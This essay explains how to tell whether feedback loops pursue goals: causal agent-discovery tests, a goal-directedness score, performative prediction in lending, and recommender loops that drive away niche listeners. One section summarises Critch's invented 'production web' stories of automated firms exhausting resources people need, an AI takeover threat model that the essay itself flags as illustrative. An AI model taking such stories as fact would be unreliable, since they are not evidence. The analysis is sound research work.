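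The next step is to cut links, because these arrows alone do not show what the mouse is after. If position no longer affected whether the mouse got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so position is only a means. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location cannot depend on any later effect. That response would disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affected its position. The algorithm therefore identifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

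A finished thermostat fails the test, because it would behave the same way if the heater cooled the room instead of warming it. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Likewise, a policy with frozen weights generally fails, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An analyst of nested loops therefore has to ask which loop adapts.

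Two parts together can also have a goal that neither has alone. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic's only objective is to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions the critic rates highly. An analyst who modelled only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system does not try to influence its surroundings, which Kenton and colleagues consider plainly wrong. A coarser graph, which treats the pair as one agent, shows that the pair has an incentive to control both its surroundings and its reward.

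### Cutting a link in a recommender

The same test applies to a recommender with three variables: this month's mix of recommendations, users' interests next month, and watch time. Suppose the service can offer one of two mixes. With a familiar mix, users watch 60 minutes a day in the first month, their interests don't change, and they watch 60 minutes a day again in the second. With a mix that includes many long series, they watch only 55 minutes a day in the first month, but some develop a taste for series, and viewing rises to 75 minutes a day in the second. (The numbers are invented.) The service repeats the two months with successive groups of new users, so that every loop can learn from the results.

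Next, we cut the link from interests to watch time by setting the second month's viewing to 60 minutes, whatever users have come to like. This is easy in a simulation, but nobody could do it exactly with real users. The table shows which mix each loop chooses for the first month.

| Loop | Link intact | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| Served model with fixed weights | Whatever its weights produce | The same |
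| Retraining on the first month's watch time | Familiar (60 against 55) | Familiar (60 against 55) |
| Retraining on both months' watch time | Series (130 against 120) | Familiar (120 against 115) |
| Selection among versions after one month | Familiar (60 against 55) | Familiar (60 against 55) |
| Selection among versions after two months | Series (130 against 120) | Familiar (120 against 115) |

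Whether a loop responds to the cut therefore depends on how long a period its results cover. Retraining and selection both respond if they use two months of results, and neither responds if they use only one. Sigerson and colleagues report that real tests typically last between three days and three months, so a company's tests may or may not be long enough to produce a response. With the link intact, changing users' interests would always increase total watch time over two months, but only a process that measures both months can detect the gain. A myopic learner can therefore be part of a system that adapts to its effect on interests, if people choose among versions of that learner by their two-month results. People can make this choice from the watch-time figures alone, without knowing anything about users' interests.

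The comparison has to use the first month's mix, because by the second month even a learner that only responds to its users' tastes would recommend more series to people who had come to like them. It would also stop doing so once those tastes no longer affected watch time, even though it had never steered anyone.

Varying how strongly series change people's tastes helps show whether interests are a means or an end. If the effect were weaker, so that the second month yielded 62 minutes instead of 75, the two-month total would be 117 minutes and selection would favour the familiar mix. Once the link to watch time is cut, the strength of the effect makes no difference. In this example, interests matter only as a means to watch time.

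The served model's output changes during an evening as the viewer's reactions enter its input, so it may drop one kind of video after a few skips and try another. An observer who blocked one route to a goal could mistake this switch for a change of means, although the model's fixed rule already included it. Training might also produce a model that infers, within a session, which recommendations succeed. Whether that counts as adapting its policy depends on whether the analyst's variables represent single recommendations or whole sessions.

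Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks may not cut the link either. Kenton and colleagues examine an earlier proposal to predict clicks from a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing them. But companies commonly fit such models to past clicks. If people responded differently to recommendations, those clicks would differ, and so would the predictions and the recommender's choices. The earlier proposal's graph had no mechanism variables, so it left out this path through the training of the user model.

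The method can also miss agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the first of two agents affects its own utility only through the second agent's choice. The first could gain by adopting a decision rule that changes how the second responds, but the algorithm is built on the assumption that agents do not do this, so it labels the first agent's choice as chance. This is a serious limitation for coupled loops, where one loop may benefit mainly through another's reaction. The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If watch time were missing from the recommender's graph, users' interests could look like the goal.

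### Scoring behaviour against a goal

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score for how well an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system optimises a particular utility function.

The supposed optimiser does not have to be perfect. For each average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond that level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

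*P*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*d*′, *s*))

Here *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of option *d* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. A β of zero means random choice, and a very large β means almost always choosing the best option. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of E[log *P*(*d* | *s*)] − log(1/*n*)

E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, *n* is the number of options, and the last term is the accuracy of a random guess. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision.

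The utility can come from a company's target, such as longer watch time. Suppose that a company repeatedly chooses between its current version and a new one. Each is equally likely to produce the longer watch time, and the company picks the better one 90 percent of the time, whichever it is. Let utility be +1 for the longer watch time and −1 for the shorter. The best-fitting β is then about 1.1, which gives the better version a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability of the company's choices is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47 bits. Random guessing scores −1 bit, so MEG is about 0.53 bits per decision.

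For comparison, MacDermott and colleagues' mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time and scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score zero. A company that always launched the new version would also score zero, because its choices would be perfectly predictable without assuming that it wanted watch time, and the assumption would not improve the predictions.

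The score can be read as the amount of evidence for the watch-time hypothesis over random choice. Twenty independent decisions at 0.53 bits each give 10.6 bits, or odds of about 1,600 to one. But comparison with random choice is a weak test, because some other goal that usually favoured the same versions might predict the launches just as well.

Success is also weaker evidence of goal-seeking when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues scored the goal-directedness of optimal policies in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three. They explain the drop by noting that more policies do well when the goal is easier, although the score rose slightly, to 18.9, with four squares. By the same reasoning, growing watch time is poor evidence of goal-seeking on a service where almost any change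 would have increased it.

MEG alone cannot distinguish a system that corrects disturbances from one that also changes its means. An autopilot in ordinary turbulence would score highly for keeping a plane level. If it were connected backwards, it would make every roll worse just as reliably and get the same score, because the basic measure treats minimising a utility like maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, in which the backwards autopilot would score below zero. An observer could compute the signed score before a system's connections were reversed, just after, and again once the slow loop had had time to act. The autopilot's score would stay negative, while a homeostat's would become positive again. MacDermott and colleagues leave using the score under interventions to future work. Even the basic score requires running different policies in the system's environment,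 which a company can do far more easily than an outside researcher.

### Processes that outlast their participants

Either formal test requires an analyst to pick out the variables that might be decisions. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that this focus on particular agents can miss a danger in the system as a whole. Robust agent-agnostic processes tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

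The more serious example is a set of invented stories about a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another, stop needing people and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. The stories vary in whether companies automate management or engineering first, and in whether banks fail to keep up or automate themselves, but they all end the same way because companies that automate less fall behind. Critch regards this competitive pressure as a control loop but prefers not to call the process an agent. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the concept, comments (as tkgilbert) that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

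The stories explain the concept but are not evidence that any real economy works this way. The restaurant example is an easier case than the market, because every walker already intends to eat there. Competition can make firms produce a lot even if none of them values production for its own sake, and it does not determine what their owners do with the proceeds. Critch's conclusion therefore needs a further argument that firms which spend resources on human interests would fall too far behind their competitors to survive.

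A substitution experiment would provide evidence about a particular system. A company could replace its ranking model, give the work to another team or change the order in which it automates tasks, and see whether the old outcome returns. It could then weaken the suspected control loop, perhaps by launching versions based on a different metric, and see whether the outcome still returns. If replacing one team permanently changed the outcome, the process would not be agent-agnostic. Critch thinks that changing individual agents and changing the pressures between them are complementary, and that both are probably necessary.

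### Whether the goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG shows only how well a system fits the formal model an observer has chosen for it. A mouse that runs to some cheese can be described as wanting that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a company's launches might serve watch time, advertising revenue or growth.

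A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that if launches affect revenue only through watch time, the company's behaviour will score at least as high for watch time as for revenue, even if managers care only about revenue. Observing more launches under the same conditions would not reveal the real aim. An experiment in which longer viewing stopped bringing in money could, by showing whether the company still launched the versions that people watched for longest. Interventions can therefore remove some of the dependence on the observer, but the observer must still think of revenue as a possible goal.

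Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker. They note that in a grid without cheese, a mouse that seeks cheese looks just like one that wanders at random. MEG is zero for both, as it should be for a measure of evidence. Their example of two mice competing for the cheese is harder. The mice observe each other and move at the same time, so each one's choice depends on the other's and the causal graph contains a cycle. The computation needed to solve such a game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Coupled loops raise the same difficulty. If the loops act in turn, an analyst can avoid the cycle by drawing separate variables for each month, but the graph then gets bigger every month.

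Looking inside a model may not show whether the loops pursue a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another classifier to predict from their weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. This evidence is limited because they tried only raw weights and two types of classifier.

Rajcic and Søgaard would put more trust in realistic simulations of many interacting agents, where researchers can observe whether a pattern of behaviour persists and how it responds to norms and interventions. Such a simulation could include both the link-cutting test and Critch's substitutions. Everyone in this dispute could agree that a system had recovered its watch time after losing autoplay and still disagree about whether it had a goal. Someone deciding whether a ban on autoplay would work mainly needs to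 know whether watch time recovers.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic about finding real goals. It proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. In the homeostat, that mechanism is the angle at which the relays close. If Ashby had changed the angle, the machine would have kept its magnets within different limits. In a company, the metric used to decide launches might have the same function. If managers replaced that metric and the product kept returning to more hours watched, some other part of the system, such as the training signal, would have to be maintaining the old goal.

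## Retraining a model on people who respond to it

Credit scoring is a convenient first case because only two processes matter: a bank retrains a model, and its customers react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the bank's model changes the data it later learns from. The bank may charge more interest to customers the model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. Customers may also rearrange their finances to look safer, and then the patterns that used to predict repayment no longer predict it.

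Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named and formalised this problem in *Performative Prediction*. Their central concept is the distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the population of cases the bank would see after deploying it. The bank usually doesn't know this function, so it can only deploy a model and look at the resulting data.

The map has no memory, so a given model always produces the same data, whichever model the bank used before. This assumes that customers finish reacting before the bank retrains. The map is therefore the kind of settled state that a reduced model uses.

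### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from using it, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss (average penalty for errors) once people had reacted to that other model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable prediction and an optimal one with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted probability exceeds 50 percent. A prediction of 75 percent is stable, because it makes the true probability 75 percent. But under squared error the optimal prediction is 83.3 percent, which is almost 7 points too high because it makes the true probability 76.7 percent. Its expected loss is still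 lower, at 0.183 against 0.188 for the stable prediction. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this lowers the expected loss by more than the exaggeration raises it.

In general, if the coin's bias is μ plus a fraction *r* of the predicted bias, the stable prediction has bias μ/(1 − *r*) and the optimal one μ/(1 − 2*r*). Retraining finds the stable model because each refit treats the current data as fixed, just as the radio manager ignored the audience's later response to adverts. Finding the optimal model requires knowing how the data would change. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the optimal model is also harder to recognise. The bank can check that a model is stable with one refit, but to confirm that it is optimal, the bank would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that model would produce.

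### When repeated retraining converges

Three quantities determine whether repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge.

- Sensitivity is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which cases must shift to turn one population into the other.
- Smoothness limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.
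- Strong convexity is the least curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss holds the best-fitting model in place when the data shift.

If the data move by one unit, the refitted model moves by at most the loss function's smoothness divided by its strong convexity. Multiplying that ratio by the sensitivity gives the loop gain for one round of deployment and retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when this gain is less than one, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

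They also constructed cases at or above the threshold in which retraining never settles, so the threshold cannot be raised in general. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so no model is stable and the refitted predictions alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

They tested the theory on a simulated lender, using real credit records for 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. The lender fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of ten features into a probability of default. Applicants can alter three features without changing whether they repay: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they have. Each applicant shifts these features in the direction that lowers the predicted risk, by the sensitivity times the feature's weight in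 the model. For example, with a sensitivity of 1 and a weight of 0.5 on open credit lines, everyone cuts their number of open lines by half a standard deviation.

Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. With the lender's settings, the theorem guarantees convergence only when sensitivity is below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value below that limit. The limit was very cautious here, since a later version of the simulation, described below, still converged at a sensitivity of 25, more than 900 times the limit. The credit records are real, but a formula determines the applicants' behaviour, so the experiment tests the mathematics and does not estimate how strongly actual borrowers respond.

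### Customers who take time to react

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give the population a memory. Each round's data depend on the current model and also on the previous round's data. Suppose that moving either one by a unit moves the new data by at most *s* units. Retraining every round then converges if

*s*(1 + smoothness / strong convexity) < 1

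When smoothness and strong convexity are equal, the stricter condition lowers the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 1/2, because a model left in place keeps moving people. The first round has an effect of *s*, later rounds add *s*², *s*³ and so on, and the total is *s*/(1 − *s*). Substituting this total for *s* in the condition of Perdomo and colleagues gives exactly the stricter one, so the limit still depends on how far people eventually move.

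Brown and colleagues also compared refitting every round with waiting until the population has nearly settled. They ran the lender simulation with three groups of applicants, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Waiting three rounds between refits took fewer refits to converge at sensitivities of 1 and 25, but refitting every round converged sooner at every setting they tried. With both methods, accuracy became high long before the model stopped changing, except at a sensitivity of 75, where accuracy rose much more slowly with waiting.

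The delay did affect applicants. At a sensitivity of 25, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the lender refitted every round. When the lender waited, the difference was 2.09 percent.

### When waiting makes retraining diverge

Waiting can do more harm than just slowing things down. For example, suppose a bank predicts the default rate *p* in some group of borrowers. The more defaults it predicts, the smaller the loans it offers, and the fewer borrowers default. If the default rate then settles at 1.1 − 1.2*p*, only a prediction of 0.5 is correct.

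The bank begins with a prediction of 0.6, fitted to a default rate of 0.6. If it waits for borrowers to adjust to each prediction before refitting, the rate falls to 0.38 and the bank predicts 0.38. The rate then rises to 0.644 and falls to 0.327. Each refit multiplies the error by −1.2, so the predictions swing wider each time until they leave the range where the formula makes sense.

Now suppose that borrowers move halfway towards their settled rate each month, and the bank refits every month. The rate starts at 0.6 and moves halfway to 0.38, reaching 0.49. The bank then predicts 0.49. The settled rate for that prediction is 0.512, so borrowers move halfway there, to 0.501. Each refit multiplies the error by −0.1, so the predictions converge to 0.5.

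More generally, if borrowers close a fraction *d* of their gap between refits, the error is multiplied by (1 − *d*) − 1.2*d*, or 1 − 2.2*d*.

| Months between refits | Share of the gap that borrowers close | Error multiplied by | Predictions after one, two and three refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.1 | 0.490, 0.501, 0.500 |
| 2 | 75% | −0.65 | 0.435, 0.542, 0.473 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.925 | 0.408, 0.586, 0.421 |
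| 4 | 93.75% | −1.0625 | 0.394, 0.613, 0.380 |
| Until borrowers settle | 100% | −1.2 | 0.380, 0.644, 0.327 |

A bank's model barely converges if the bank refits it every three months, and fails to converge if the bank waits four. The timescales are best separated in the last row, where the reduced model describes the system perfectly and correctly predicts that it diverges.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a slow enough controller is safe, because those controllers moved only a little while the other process settled. This bank refits rarely, but each refit moves the model all the way to fit the current data. If borrowers have moved only halfway when the bank refits, the data reflect only part of their response, so the model changes less.

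The bank could reduce the swings itself by waiting for borrowers to settle and then moving its prediction only halfway to the new data. Each retraining would again multiply the error by −0.1. If the bank moved its prediction a tenth of the way instead, each retraining would multiply the error by 0.78, and the predictions would approach 0.5 without swinging past it.

This kind of caution works only against correcting feedback. Suppose instead that a high predicted default rate raises interest rates and causes more defaults, so that the default rate settles at −0.1 + 1.2*p*. A prediction of 0.5 would still come true, but each refit now multiplies any error by 1 + 0.2*d*. This factor is above one if borrowers move at all between refits, so gradual reactions slow the divergence but don't prevent it.

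The halfway rule is a special case of one of Brown and colleagues' examples, but their guarantee doesn't cover it with these numbers. The guarantee depends only on the sizes of the two effects, 0.5 from the previous default rate and 0.6 from the prediction, and doesn't account for their opposite signs, which make them nearly cancel.

### Penalties, outsiders and missing data

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies models that strongly influence outcomes. He writes the average outcome as the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and β times the model's prediction. In the bank example, the stable signal is 1.1 and β is −1.2. Penalising the square of each prediction with weight λ changes the error multiplier from β to β/(1 + λ), so the waiting bank's retraining converges for any λ above 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.8.

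The penalty also moves the end point, here from 0.5 to 0.41. But Hardt shows that two refits provide enough information to correct this distortion or to do without the penalty. The waiting bank's first three predictions were 0.6, 0.38 and 0.644. Dividing the second change by the first gives β = 0.264/(−0.22) = −1.2. The stable signal is then 0.38 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the stable prediction is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. The bank could adopt this prediction directly, whereas further retraining would have moved it further away.

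This calculation assumes that people have finished responding to each model before the next refit. For the bank that refits every month, it still gives a stable prediction of 0.5, but it estimates β as −0.1. An analyst would conclude that borrowers hardly respond to the model, when their full response is twelve times as strong.

Hardt concludes that under reinforcing feedback, retraining eventually settles on an item's quality even if clicks are 90 percent the result of the platform's ranking and 10 percent the result of quality. The initial error halves about every seven refits. This holds when every item responds equally to being ranked highly. But in Hardt's formula for unequal responses, an item's score settles, without a penalty, at its stable signal divided by 1 − β, where β is the strength of the item's response. If two videos have the same stable signal of 0.1 but βs of 0.9 and 0.5,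 their scores settle at 1 and 0.2, so retraining rates the first five times as highly as the second.

Some of the people in the data may not respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture of a part that reacts to the model and a part that changes for outside reasons. If the second part makes up a share α of the data, the loop gain is multiplied by 1 − α. In the bank example, the waiting bank would converge if more than a sixth of borrowers ignored its predictions.

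The outside part, which doesn't respond to the model, can also make retraining harder, because the stable model changes whenever that part does. Lee and Zrnic simulated credit scoring with records for 30,000 people and measured how much worse the retrained model did than the model that would have been stable in each round. When they redrew the outside population at random every round, the lender did better if that population's share faded quickly. This is because each retrained model was fitted to the previous round's population. When they kept the outside population fixed, the lender did better the larger that share remained.

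A lender also learns who repays only among the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can mislead retraining even if nobody reacts to the model. In their example every applicant would repay, but the lender rejects one type of applicant, which makes up nine tenths of the total. Retraining on the accepted tenth makes the model as confident as it can be that the accepted type repays. Because one weight governs both types, the model also becomes as confident as it can be that the rejected type does not. The lender keeps rejecting that type, so no later data can correct the error. A lender whose model stops changing therefore cannot infer that it has reached the stable model for all its applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst plausible repayment rates for rejected applicants, and in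 their lending simulation this came close to retraining with complete data.

### Who moves first

A stable model resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given what the other is doing now. An optimal model resembles a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a choice knowing that the other will respond. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Nash parallel to show that just above a loop gain of one, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method. The bank example avoids this difficulty because it has only one number to find.

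Earlier work assumed that the institution leads, since it publishes a model and people respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on how often each side updates. The slower side leads because the faster side settles into its best response between the slower side's moves. For example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past that particular filter, so the filter leads. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, then for most of the week the filter has already learned from the new emails. The spammers therefore lead, and have to plan for how the filter will respond.

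Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people who adapt to it, such as spammers, and reactive if it updates faster. They prove that if the difference in speed is large enough, a proactive decision-maker reaches the equilibrium in which it leads, and a reactive one reaches the equilibrium in which the people lead. Both results assume that the people learn well enough for their average loss to approach that of the best fixed choice.

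Being slower is not enough, though. The bank that waited for its borrowers to settle was the slower side, but it refitted as if the data were fixed, so it could at best have reached a stable model. The proactive decision-maker in the theorem deploys models with small random changes, waits for agents to react to each, and moves towards those that end up with lower loss. The guaranteed bound on its average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of deployments, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many deployments. At one a week, 10,000 deployments would take 192 years, although actual progress could be faster than the guarantee.

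The difference in speed does not always have to be extreme. If agents improve their position step by step and start each period where they left off, a fixed number of steps per deployment can give the same rate of convergence. The agents never settle completely, but their lag shrinks as the decision-maker's changes get smaller.

### Why both sides may want the agents to lead

Zrnic and colleagues found standard learning problems in which the decision-maker and the agents both do at least as well, and sometimes better, when the agents lead, even though one might expect the decision-maker to prefer leading.

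Their simplest case is a linear regression in which agents can raise their features by up to some budget *B* to get a higher score. Suppose there is one feature, with a true weight of 1. If the agents raise it by *m* and the model is then refitted, the feature's new weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), because a manipulated feature is worse evidence. The agents' gain is *m*/(1 + *m*²), which is largest at *m* = 1, so agents who anticipate the refit stop there even if their budget is larger. When the decision-maker leads, the published weight is fixed before the agents respond, so they use their whole budget.

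| *B* = 2, no other noise | Manipulation | Agents' gain in score | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If *B* is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression when only agents whose true label is unfavourable, such as spammers, can manipulate their features.

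The experiments used artificial datasets of 100 cases and ran for 50,000 periods, with the faster side updating 100 or 200 times in each period. With a manipulation budget of 2, both sides did better when the agents led if 10 or 50 percent of cases were genuine positives, which correspond to legitimate emails. At 90 percent, who led made no difference in the long run, and with a budget of 1 it made no difference at any of these shares. When manipulation was penalised instead of capped, the advantage of having the agents lead shrank as the penalty rose. The results agree with the theory, but all the agents were algorithms rather than people.

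The restraint in these models also depends on the assumption that the whole population of agents acts as one player. A single spammer among thousands has almost no effect on the next filter, so that spammer would gain by manipulating as much as possible while the others held back. If every spammer reasoned this way, the benefit of leading would disappear, so a real population probably has to coordinate before it can lead.

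Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed ride-hailing drivers agreeing to log off at the same time. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on to earn the higher fares. The company had far more computing power, and its algorithm reacted much faster than drivers could organise. The tactic worked because of that speed, since an algorithm that adjusted fares once a week would have missed a brief shortage.

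If both sides prefer to lead, each may delay its updates to be the slower one. Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction at all.

### Equilibrium or goal

The monthly-refitting bank reaches a prediction of 0.5 from any starting point, which is one part of system-level goal-seeking, but it does not find new routes to that outcome. If a change in loan terms made the default rate settle at 0.8 − 1.2*p*, predictions and defaults would both move to 0.36, and nothing would bring them back to 0.5. If the feedback became reinforcing, each refit would move the prediction further from the default rate it was meant to match, and the bank would keep refitting in the same way. The training process adapts its model to whatever data it gets, but the bank and its borrowers together do not act to preserve any particular default rate, or even accurate predictions.

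The link-cutting test can show whether a learner is trying to influence the coin. If someone froze the coin at its present probability, a retrained model that predicts 75 percent would keep predicting 75. A performatively optimal model would drop from 83 percent to 77, because the extra 6 points served only to make the coin more lopsided. Ordinary retraining therefore does not aim to change people, even when it does change them. The proactive decision-maker of Zrnic and colleagues does aim to change them in this sense, since it keeps the models that do well after people have reacted.

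In the spam example each side has its own goal, and the equilibrium is a by-product. When the agents lead in the regression case, raising their budget from 2 to 3 changes nothing, because their own interest in a high score still leads them to stop at 1. This could look like a system holding manipulation at a set level, even though it isn't. When the decision-maker leads, the same change raises its loss from 0.40 to 0.45, and neither side can bring it back down.

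The drivers plainly had a goal, and they used the pricing algorithm to pursue it. To attribute the goal to the drivers and algorithm as a coupled system, we would need further evidence, such as fares rising again by some other route after the company had learned to ignore mass log-offs and the original organisers had left.

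## A music service whose niche listeners leave

The people in the lending examples did not quit, but listeners to a music service can, and the service then stops collecting data on what they like. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, starting with two groups of 1,000 users whom a model served equally well. By chance, the model made slightly more errors on one group, and a few more of its members left. The next model fitted the other group better because that group supplied more data. After 500 rounds, hardly anyone from the first group remained.

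*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to music. It treats the recommender as learning quickly from whoever uses the service, and listeners as slowly changing how often they use it. Two of the six authors work at Amazon Music, and the study includes logs from an unnamed commercial music service.

### The reduced system

Every listener in the model is either mainstream or niche, and so is every song. Listeners like only songs of their own kind, so the recommender has to guess which kind of listener has arrived. It computes a weighted sum of the listener's features and guesses "mainstream" if the sum is positive. Mainstream listeners make up a share *p* of the population. Each group has an arrival rate, αₘ for mainstream and αₙ for niche, which is the probability that a listener from that group turns up when given the chance. A correct guess slightly raises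 the arrival rate of the listener's group, and a wrong guess lowers it by the same amount.

The formal assumption is the one from two-timescale stochastic approximation: the listeners' step size becomes negligible compared with the recommender's. (A later sentence in the paper calls the arrival rates the faster variable. This is a slip, since the derivation treats them as the slow one.) The analyst can therefore freeze the arrival rates and find the best weights for the current audience:

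θ = *A*⁻¹[*p*αₘμₘ − (1 − *p*)αₙμₙ]

Here μₘ and μₙ are the average features of the mainstream and niche groups. The matrix *A* combines how features vary among the people who arrive with a penalty λ on large weights. The bracketed term pulls the weights towards the mainstream average and away from the niche average, in proportion to how often each group arrives.

The next step is the audience's response to those weights. If the recommender guesses right for a fraction *q*ₘ of mainstream arrivals and *q*ₙ of niche arrivals, then

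αₘ′ = *p*αₘ(2*q*ₘ − 1)

αₙ′ = (1 − *p*)αₙ(2*q*ₙ − 1)

with both rates kept between 0 and 1. Because θ depends only on the arrival rates, so do *q*ₘ and *q*ₙ, and these two equations are the whole reduced model. A group's arrival rate grows when the recommender guesses right for more than half of its members, and shrinks otherwise.

The candidate long-run outcomes are the corners of a square. At (1, 1) both groups stay, at (1, 0) only mainstream listeners stay, at (0, 1) only niche listeners stay, and at (0, 0) everyone has left. Shashidhar and colleagues prove that the system cannot end at (0, 0). The fitted weights always separate the two groups at least partly in the right direction, so the recommender cannot be worse than a coin toss for both groups at once.

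That result depends on the coin toss being the break-even point. Real listeners might leave a service that guesses right 60 percent of the time, and then both groups could leave. The model also has no newcomers, so a group that reaches zero never returns. Hashimoto and colleagues add new users in every round, which keeps a neglected group from vanishing.

### The threshold

To see when niche listeners drift away, take the score that the recommender gives to the average niche listener:

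*p*αₘ*C* − (1 − *p*)αₙ*N*

*N* is μₙᵀ*A*⁻¹μₙ, which is always positive. *C* is μₘᵀ*A*⁻¹μₙ, which measures how far the two groups' average features point the same way. If the score is positive, the recommender takes most niche listeners for mainstream ones, and they come less often. Rearranging gives the condition

*p* > *p*\* = αₙ*N* / (αₘ*C* + αₙ*N*)

If *C* is negative for every audience, the score is never positive and both groups stay, however small the niche group is. If *C* is positive, niche listeners leave when the mainstream share rises above a limit. There may also be a lower limit, below which the mainstream listeners leave instead.

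In the baseline simulation, mainstream listeners have average features (2, 5) and niche listeners have (−0.5, 2). Both arrival rates start at 0.5. Shashidhar and colleagues give a *p*\* of 0.35 for this case. With a mainstream share of 0.5, the system went to (1, 0) and lost its niche listeners. With a share of 0.25, it went towards (1, 1).

The formula itself gives a higher figure at the starting point, about 0.46 when *p* is 0.5. The two tested shares fall on the same sides of either number, but the gap matters for shares in between. Following the reduced equations from the same start gives these results:

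| Mainstream share *p* | *p*\* at the start | Niche arrivals at first | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | Rise | Both groups stay |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | Rise, then fall | Niche listeners leave |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | Fall | Niche listeners leave |

The starting value changes with *p* because *A* depends on *p*. The dividing line between the two long-run outcomes is about 0.35, so that figure can be used to predict where the system ends up. The formula evaluated at the starting point gives only the direction in which the system first moves.

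A threshold below one half means that mainstream listeners can crowd out the others without being a majority. In this example, that is partly because their average features are larger and have more influence on the weights. The threshold also depends on the choice to leave a constant term out of the recommender's weighted sum. Without one, the recommender cannot place its dividing line between two groups whose features point the same way. With a fitted constant, the starting threshold in the baseline would be about 0.73 instead of 0.46, so mainstream listeners could still crowd out the others, but only if they made up a much larger share of the audience.

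### A recovery that reverses

Shashidhar and colleagues also describe a system that changes direction. Half the listeners are mainstream, both arrival rates start at 0.5, and the niche group is somewhat easier to recognise than in the baseline. At first *p*\* is 0.532, just above the actual share of 0.5, so both groups come more often and the system moves towards full retention. But the mainstream rate grows much faster, and by the time the rates are about 0.601 and 0.506, *p*\* has fallen to 0.49. Niche listeners then start to leave, and the system ends at (1, 0).

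The last two columns of this table follow from their settings.

| Stage | Arrival rates (mainstream, niche) | Correct guesses, mainstream | Correct guesses, niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5 | 87% | 56% |
| Turning point | 0.601, 0.506 | 90% | Just under 50% |
| End | 1, 0 | 99% | 3% |

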